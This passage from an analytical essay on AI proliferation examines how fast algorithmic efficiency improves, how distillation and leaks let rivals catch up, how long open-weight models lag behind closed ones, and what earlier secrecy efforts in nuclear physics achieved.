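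Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Gains multiply, so logarithms are the fair way to divide the credit. The two scale-dependent changes contribute log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88 percent. The total gain of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000.

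### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the final runs took three days on eight older GPUs. Reaching 10²² FLOP requires extending the LSTM curve roughly 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485× or 35,860×, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues warn that few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap.

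The 3,360 figure is uncertain, but more than one experiment supports the claim that the gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues understated the effect. They counted mixture-of-experts as a flat 2× gain, while one later study put the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another put it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. These two studies differ widely on the size of the gain, but in both it rises with compute.

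For a small group with a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 might amount to a gain of about 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would give in cheaper hardware.

Scale also affects who can recognize a good method. A scale-dependent improvement may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small tests that most researchers can run. For example, Sanderson and colleagues found that sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words, roughly doubled the compute needed by their 50-million-weight model but added almost none at 110 million weights. Forethought points out that such improvements are easier to recognize with a large cluster. If nobody had yet thought of the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that somebody would soon notice.

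### Gains that need no extra compute

Some improvements do help small builders. Sanderson and colleagues sorted well-known methods into those that help mainly at large scale and those that help at any scale. The first group includes the transformer, with a gain of 20 to 50× on the translation tasks of 2017, and mixture-of-experts. The second includes rotary embeddings and layer normalization, each with a gain of about 1.7×. Layer normalization keeps the values inside a network within a steady range. The second group also includes FlashAttention, which arranges the attention calculation to suit a GPU's memory. It leaves the number of operations unchanged but shortened the researchers' training runs by about a fifth to a third.

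Together these three improvements gave a 3.5× gain in the 50-million-weight model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from this that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it, since researchers could keep finding similar improvements on whatever machines they had.

That seems right, but the same package gave only a 1.8× gain in the 110-million-weight model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped every run at 50,000 steps, when full training would take about 600,000. Still, the gains were supposed to hold at any scale, and they shrank by about half when the model doubled in size. Even a 3.5× gain would only reduce the cost of a $10 million training run to about $3 million, which some additional companies could afford, but not many individuals.

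### Same methods, very different results

Experiments on tiny models can't show what happens in practice, when hundreds of developers use broadly the same public methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their estimated training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

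ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(c) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score after a correction for lucky guesses, and c is the compute. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent.

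The equation also expresses a developer's skill as an equivalent amount of compute. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, so its models score as if they had 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 61, times the compute of similar models from small developers. DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

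Those differences are large for a field in which everyone knows the transformer. They suggest that improvements beyond a method's published core can cut the compute it needs by a factor of ten or more. But some of the difference may reflect the test used to measure it. Microsoft came out ahead of DeepSeek, whose engineering other companies admire. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from artificial, textbook-like text, and a multiple-choice test of knowledge may reward that more than most real work does. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose secrets would matter most here, are so uncertain that their advantage might be zero.

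At the frontier, compute far outweighs all of this. It accounts for 77 percent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Compute rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the two models.

That last number is probably too high. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appeared a year after GPT-4.5, says only that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶ FLOP and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would explain about two thirds of the improvement between the two models instead of all of it. Compute was still the main driver when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimated models, so that finding probably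 holds even if the percentages are wrong. They also left out models trained to reason at length, which have since become standard at the frontier.

### The same score for less

Mertens and colleagues found a much less reassuring trend below the frontier, where the least compute a major developer's model needed to score at least 15 percent fell 50-fold in roughly two years. In early 2023 the smallest such model was Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the end of their data it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. With small developers included, the fall is about 8,000-fold.

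However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights, which it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and using the bigger model to teach the smaller one. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training the bigger model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. Only a group that already had the bigger model could have made Minitron with a fiftieth of the compute.

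*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher rate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and estimates catch-up efficiency, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. For each level of a combined test score, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year, or by half every three months. An average weighted by the author's trust in each line gave a fall of about 60-fold a year. His own forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

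Each line is based on only a few models, so one developer that uses compute wastefully or sparingly can change its slope. Ho, who reviewed the whole subject for the research group Epoch AI in 2026, notes that one of MIRI's score levels implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. He also notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year, but it is more likely that xAI used more compute than it needed.

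The top of the range also looks less plausible when extended over several years. If the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today fell by a factor of 60 every year, then after five years one H100 could train a model with that capability in about two minutes. The rate may describe 2023 to 2025 fairly well and still be useless for predicting 2030.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls 10-fold each year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×, though he says this guess could easily change. Even 10× seemed suspiciously high to him. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look that different.

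### What goes into an efficiency figure

Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to resolve this by breaking the figures into components. One component is scale-dependence. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger models, the transformer's advantage would have grown with each one. A statistician comparing these models with old LSTMs would have reported steady algorithmic progress, even though nothing new had been invented after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a calculation, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models shows algorithmic progress of 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but none when measured against ordinary transformers.

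A second ingredient is fitting software to particular chips. Byrnes guesses that this can be worth 20× compared with a careless first version, but it has a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip. He also suspects that some hardware growth is counted again as algorithmic progress. When a company buys more chips, it may lose efficiency because they spend longer waiting for each other. If clever programming wins that efficiency back, its engineers may record a 1.5× algorithmic gain when an outsider would see only more chips. Byrnes thinks this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that efficiency improves about 4× a year. Over seven years that would compound to 16,000×, which Byrnes finds incredible, though he feels odd lecturing one of the people who know most about training language models. Some readers replied that Amodei meant only the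 current rate.

As a check, he took the *nanochat* project, which at the time could match GPT-2 for about a 600th of what OpenAI had paid seven years before. His rough division is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (software fitted to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

On these guesses the core learner improved by about 26 percent a year.

Other measurements of narrow progress give similarly low rates. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used results from a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible, and found gains of about 1.6× a year with the data and model size held constant. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined each year's model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text were worth 12×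 and six years of better recipes 3.7×. Together they gave about 15×, or 1.57× a year. The product of the two separate gains would be 44×, even though Patel and Han found that better text and better recipes raised test scores mostly independently.

These low figures come from small models, where gains that depend on scale barely appear, and they may also be out of date. One reader of Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that they had set out to explain progress up to 2023 and that he considers the later methods important. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge mainly defends the claim in the title, but he also saw signs that new optimizers, new forms of attention and reinforcement learning had begun to contribute more.

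The last large factor is distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of catch-up efficiency normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model, as with Minitron. This is a mistake when measuring the quality of algorithms, but it may be the right choice when assessing proliferation, because the larger model already exists by the time others are catching up.

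Prices for using a finished model fall partly for the same reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance had dropped 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a drop of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks most of that 3-fold drop comes from distillation from ever better large models. Lower running costs matter much more to someone who steals or downloads weights than to someone who has only the algorithm and must still pay for training.

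### Which figure matters for proliferation

DeepSeek paid about $5.6 million for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a dangerous capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million at the same price. The table shows how long that cost would take to fall to what a small company or a determined individual could pay, if chip prices stayed the same. The times differ by decades depending on the rate used.

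| Fall in compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach $1 million | Years to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, small models with fixed data and size | 11 | 21 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Catch-up efficiency is the right kind of figure for premise 3, because people who want a dangerous system don't care whether they save compute through a clever architecture, filtered text or the answers of a stronger model. Something like Ho's 10× is a reasonable middle estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of 3× to 60× and projects that, if the trend continues, dangerous training would move first to small clusters that no government monitors and perhaps eventually to a single consumer GPU, at which point limits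 on compute would stop working.

But the fast rates are for followers who can learn from the leader's finished model. If the first company to build a dangerous system kept the system and its outputs private, and only the algorithm leaked, rivals could still collect better public data and tune their software, but they could not distill. They would then be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. It is hard to say how much nearer, because nobody has measured catch-up without distillation for recent models. Ho notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

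The starting price matters as much as how fast it falls. At $170 million, a leaked algorithm would be immediately useful to large technology companies and any sufficiently motivated state, perhaps a few dozen actors in all. Premise 3 is already true for them. Frontier developers are increasing their compute about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so followers may stay behind the leaders indefinitely. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, followers will reach that level too.

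These rates are weak evidence about a new kind of learner. The transformer cut training compute 20- to 50-fold on the tasks it was first used for, and a bigger change might cut it much further in one step. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like learner would cost about $10,000 to train, its initial cost would already be in the last column of the table.

### Data and engineering skill

A group with the algorithm and the chips still needs training data. The corpora in Patel and Han's experiment were all public, so anyone could have gotten that 12× by downloading them. But much of the data that frontier developers use is private. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

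An older case gives some idea of how much compute private data can save. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two openly developed model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, although nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference. Byrnes suspected that it came from books. Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of them, presumably from Google's scans, while the public dataset used for the other two had about a tenth of a terabyte. Better tuning could also explain the difference, but in either case outsiders had not caught up after two years of open publication.

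Large models may depend less on carefully selected data. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has to limit what it stores, while a large one can absorb nearly everything and sort it out. The shortage would then be in the total amount of text and in records of people doing skilled work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it. That conclusion is about leading developers with enormous resources. A small group with only the algorithm would have more trouble getting enough data, unless it could generate the data with somebody else's model.

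The effect of engineering skill is harder to estimate. By the same commenter's figures, expert teams have used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' theoretical speed in large runs since 2019. That share has improved little because each bigger cluster brings new delays that cancel the gains. A team that managed 10 percent would need three to five times as much chip time for the same training.

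Bad settings can do more damage than slow code. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with the plain one-line rule when they used more than 128 examples per step, though another group, with different settings, had brought that rule close to the best modern optimizer. Patel and Han's reconstruction of GPT-3 became unstable on one of their text collections. Both teams that ran into trouble had the published recipe and were training models thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so a failed run wasted only an afternoon. A group can't afford many failed runs at $170 million each, and it would have to learn on smaller models, where some of the problems don't appear.

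## How fast AI insights are copied or found again

These costs matter only to a group that already knows the method. Under premise 2, a short method soon reaches other groups, because someone passes it on or they find it themselves. In the best-documented cases, capable rivals roughly matched a new AI result two to seven months after its discoverer announced it, even without a published method. After full publication, the first small copies took days. There is no comparable figure for a method that its discoverer kept completely secret, because outsiders wouldn't know when it was discovered.

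### Papers, people and theft

Insights spread most easily through publication. Google researchers described the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released the first GPT model, which used it. The leading American companies now publish much less about their best methods, though DeepSeek and some other developers still describe theirs in detail.

Know-how also spreads when researchers change employers. An algorithmic secret may be only a sentence long, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, and researchers often take such secrets to a new employer. (Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, runs a security research center at Georgetown University.) Researchers also bring tacit knowledge. Three from DeepMind and Meta, including a co-author of the Chinchilla work, founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and it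 released a strong small model that September. Rumors are vaguer but can arrive earlier. Press reports of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI, called Q*, appeared in November 2023, ten months before the company released a reasoning model.

Toner lists three thefts. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied confidential files, many about Google's AI chips, while working there. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. Only the OpenAI case involved algorithmic insights, and Toner doesn't connect it to any rival's model. But successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so we can't reliably estimate the true number of thefts from the known cases.

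### Why an announcement helps rivals

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals put a lot of effort into a result once they know it is possible. Roger Bannister ran the first mile under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. Landy had been within a few seconds of four minutes for over a year, so he might have done it that summer even if Bannister had not. It is similarly unclear whether many quick replications in AI happened because a rival had shown the result was possible or would have happened anyway.

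Still, there is a good reason to expect the effect. Suppose a lab gives an idea a 10 percent chance of working. Even if the idea is sound, each attempt fails 80 percent of the time, because of a bug or a badly chosen setting. After five failures, the lab should put the chance that the idea works at

0.1 × 0.8⁵ / (0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 3.5 percent

and would be sensible to give up. If a rival's announcement had first raised the lab's estimate from 10 to 95 percent, the same five failures would leave it at 86 percent, and the lab would be sensible to keep looking for the bug. The announcement need not include any technical detail. Learning algorithms are especially prone to this problem, since a correct method with the wrong step size looks just like a bad method.

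### Dated replications

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. It disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning to think before answering, and it published charts in which accuracy rose with more of this training and with more thinking time. But it kept the algorithm secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online 69 days later. Alibaba followed about a week after that, and Google in December. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of the method, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview.

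The hints did not reveal how simple the method could be. Many outsiders guessed that o1 used a tree search over possible reasoning steps, or a second network to score each step. Guo and colleagues tried both at DeepSeek with little success, but the group-relative rule with rewards for correct answers worked. Four days after R1 came out, a small group at Berkeley reported that the same approach had taught a 3-billion-weight model to solve a number puzzle for about $30, which was a toy result but enough to confirm the idea.

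AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a similar case. It won a blind competition in November 2020, and for months outsiders had little more than a talk and a short summary to work from. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics, led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, got "pretty close" to reproducing it within seven months. Their system beat earlier academic programs by a wide margin but did not fully equal DeepMind's accuracy. DeepMind published its method in July 2021, along with code for running the system but not for training it. Even with the full description, another academic group took until mid-2022 to train a copy that matched the original, which was longer than the first team had taken to get close without it.

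| Result | What outsiders had | Who followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | a talk and a short summary | Baker's laboratory, nearly as accurate | under 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | a paper with pseudocode, but no program | Chai Discovery, a startup | 4 months |
| o1, September 2024 | charts and sample answers | DeepSeek | 69 days (preview), 130 days (R1) |
| R1, January 2025 | a paper and the weights | the Berkeley group, on a toy problem | 4 days |

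The followers in these cases already had the other resources they needed. Baker's laboratory had decades of experience with proteins and access to a public database of known structures. DeepSeek had a good language model and had published the group-relative rule seven months before o1 appeared. Copying took longer where the other resources were scarce. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it for nearly a year, although its basic design was largely known.

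The measured delay also depends on the starting date. R1 came 130 days after o1 but 14 months after the first reports about Q*, and OpenAI's researchers must have had the method working for some time before they released anything. People also remember quick, successful copies better than failed attempts. Two to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the time from a public demonstration to a rival's version, but the time from the original discovery is longer.

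### Copying and a tenfold compute gap

Fast copying doesn't let a poorer company overtake a richer one. Epoch AI considers developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The leaders also learn from others, because they read the academic literature, study open-weight models, and hire people from universities and smaller firms. If both sides get the same twofold saving from a new method, the gap in compute is still tenfold. Even a company that understood the method instantly might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. In practice, MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments to find out what works than on their final training runs.

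DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests, but OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

The argument is convincing about who will lead, but premise 2 requires only that others learn the method. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100 units of compute with existing methods, and that the leader has 50 units and a follower has 5. A new method that makes compute 20 times as effective gives the leader the equivalent of 1,000 units and the follower 100. Both can now build the system, though the leader is still ten times ahead. If the method is a scale-dependent improvement that makes compute only 10 times as effective at the follower's size, the follower has the equivalent of 50 units and can't build the system until it can buy more chips.

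### Distillation copies skill without the method

Because distillation transfers abilities without the method behind them, it makes replication times hard to interpret.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek compared using R1's training method with copying its answers. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, much as they had trained R1-Zero, and it scored 47 percent on the high-school mathematics contest. They trained another copy without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. It scored 72.6 percent, not far below R1's 79.8. For a small developer with access to R1, copying its answers was therefore far more useful than knowing the method behind it.

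Distilling R1 also took little data, about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller student models learn less, and how much less depends on the subject. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 percent on a common set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3, but only 33.8 percent on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5. Epoch AI thinks that, averaged over many kinds of task, distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

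In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), but thinks it is probably not the main reason Chinese developers follow American ones so closely. She thinks other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese researchers and other forms of theft, though she acknowledges that the public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributes. Her judgment fits DeepSeek's results, since R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error and o1's reasoning was mostly hidden.

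The distinction matters most when a leader keeps a dangerous model private, which stops distillation but not the other routes.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models give the most regular measurements of how far followers are behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, compared with 130 days for R1 at its release and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of many tests.

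The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have practiced for the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. The three-month figure may therefore understate the lag somewhat.

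None of these figures is the time it takes followers to learn a method. Roughly,

observed lag = time to learn the method + time to build and release a model − time the leader held its own model back

Suppose a follower learns the method on the day the leader finishes training, then takes four months to train, test and release its own model. The observed lag between releases is three months if the leader waits one month to release its model, but only one month if the leader waits three. In both cases, the follower was never behind in knowledge. Raschka warns that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag in capability longer than his chart shows.

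The lag can also mislead in the other direction, since a follower that relies on distillation may keep up for years without knowing the leader's best methods. Some of the lag is also deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the weights. That can't explain the six to seven months in Barry's comparison, whose best model came from another company, but it means that a developer whose model scores poorly at hacking may still know how to do better.

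Since the start of 2025, the leading open-weight models have mostly stayed within several months of the best public ones. The steadiness of this lag is more informative than its length. If one company had found a core learner that was a hundred times more efficient and kept it secret, its released models should have pulled away from everyone else's. So either no one has found such a method, or it has spread, or the company that found it has kept its best models private.

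### Two independent discoveries in 2026

In the record so far, independent discovery is hard to tell apart from copying. The distinction is clearer in two cases from late 2026, because AI models inside competing companies made the discoveries.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT at about the same time. Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core of its version on October 16, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, and that OpenAI's model reached a similar result "independently and concurrently". OpenAI's paper is dated October 25. Specialists had missed the algorithm for 27 years, or 324 months. If each group had found it at a random time in that period, the chance of both finding it within a month of each other would be roughly 2 in 324, or about 0.6 percent. A shared cause is much more likely, and the obvious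 one is that both companies' models had become good enough at around the same time.

A hint from OpenAI may also have helped. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 open problems, many of them in theoretical computer science. Anyone at a rival company who saw them had a new reason to try a strong model on the field's most famous questions. Anthropic's model succeeded ten days later, though it is a guess that the release had any influence.

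The simpler proofs that appeared within days are evidence about a different route, because Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote them with the companies' papers in front of them. Computational Complexity praises the two for aiming at simplicity rather than the best possible speed. Their proofs show how fast experts can shorten a published idea. This also matters for premise 1, because the first version of a dangerous learner might be long and clumsy for only a week.

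The other case is more worrying. In a joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Their AI Models Found Weaknesses in Internet Encryption*, quotes them as also withholding "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders can't tell whether the finds were days or months apart.

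Secrecy at one company would not have kept others from getting this knowledge. According to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs", which is presumably one reason both companies are hurrying to replace their own encryption by mid-2027. Rivals also now know from the announcement that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, that AI models can find them, and that the newer post-quantum standards don't share them, which narrows the search to older systems. The companies still had good reason to announce this, because defenders need the warning. How long it takes a third group to find the same weaknesses will be one of the best tests of premise 2 so far.

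### How far this carries over to learning algorithms

In both cases the question was public and precise. Everyone in the field knew what a faster 3-SAT algorithm would have to do, whereas nobody can specify in advance exactly what a new core learner should look like. A computer can also check a proof easily, and once the proof is correct the work is over. A learner, unlike the 3-SAT algorithm, has to perform well in practice. Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

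The cost of testing probably matters most. Suppose a search for a new learner fails 1,000 times before it succeeds. The failures would cost $10 million at the $10,000 per training run that Byrnes's figures imply, which many companies could pay. If each run cost $1 million, the failures would cost $1 billion, and only a handful of companies would try. Even proof searches often fail. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity.

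Anthropic and OpenAI, which made these discoveries at nearly the same time, have some of the world's largest computing budgets and strongest models. Their finds are good evidence that if one leading developer discovered a new learning algorithm, a second would soon have it too. They are much weaker evidence that a university group would, let alone a hobbyist.

### AI systems that look for learning rules

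AI systems have already found some learning rules. In 2023 a team at Google searched through millions of small programs for a better version of the one-line training rule and found one that it named Lion:

w ← w − η × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

Here g is the current list of slopes and m is a running average of past ones (the full rule also shrinks the weights slightly at each step). The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every weight moves by the same amount. The rule is simpler than Adam, which most developers used at the time. The search produced a longer program with redundant lines, which the researchers removed by hand.

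In October 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Junhyuk Oh went further by using a neural network as the learning rule for a population of game-playing agents. The network takes in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to learn toward. The team adjusted the network's weights so that agents using it earned more reward. The resulting rule beat every human-designed rule on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and did well on games that weren't used to develop it.

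The search method that found that rule can be described in a paper, but the rule itself is a list of trained weights, so an employee would have to take a copy of the file to leak it. A rival that knew the method could run the search again.

Coding agents now do this kind of work on language models, so far with modest results. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent experiment on *nanochat* for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. These changes adjusted an existing learner, and the agent tested them on a small model, where an improvement that helps only at larger scale could easily have looked useless.

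If AI systems find the next core learner, secrecy may last only as long as the discoverer's lead in AI. Anthropic's model used 14 million tokens to find the 3-SAT algorithm. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400, not counting failed searches. Recent lags suggest that open-weight models could become equally good at such problems some months after a comparable closed model goes on sale. Thousands of people could then afford to repeat the search, though for a learning algorithm they would also have to pay for the training runs that test each candidate.

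## What happened to earlier compact secrets in nuclear physics and cryptography

Modern AI is too young to show how long people can contain a dangerous method when they seriously try. Nuclear physics and cryptography have much longer records. In both fields, some of the most important secrets could be stated very briefly, and governments badly wanted to keep them. Enough of the archives are now open to estimate how long secrecy delayed their spread.

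### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In such a reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. The reaction grows if, on average, more than one neutron from each split goes on to split another nucleus, and it dies out if fewer than one does. By January 1939 physicists knew that uranium nuclei could split. Whether a chain reaction would work then depended heavily on one number, the average number of neutrons that each split releases.

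Szilard tried to keep that number out of print. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, only two groups were doing the necessary experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and the other in Paris, led by Frédéric Joliot. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the subject, but in March he agreed to hold back the group's papers. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington also promised their support.

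Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They had probably also seen a news release that wrongly described their latest finding as a confirmation of American work. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The secret had lasted about five weeks, and it ended because one of the two groups that could measure the number of neutrons chose to publish.

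A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, was more successful. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard, and the result stayed unpublished. German scientists measured the same quantity later that year, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

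The Germans were like a lab that tries a sound learning algorithm, hits a bug and drops the idea. If Fermi had published, they would have had a reason to look for their mistake. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the German project also received far less government money than the American one.

By the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, had persuaded American journals to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Physicists ran this system without any government involvement. But it began only as France was falling to the German army, and it depended on the field being small and publishing in only a handful of journals. An AI researcher today can post a method online in minutes without going through a journal.

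### What outsiders worked out

In August 1945 the US government released a history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Officials wanted an informed public debate and hoped to prevent wild speculation, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The report explained in general terms how the project had made its fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but left out much about the weapon itself. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, recounts how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out that autumn to figure out how the bomb worked and publish the details.

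In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far outsiders could get in designing a nuclear weapon. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design using only public sources. Neither had worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn then left. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the team could communicate with its supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions would not give away answers.

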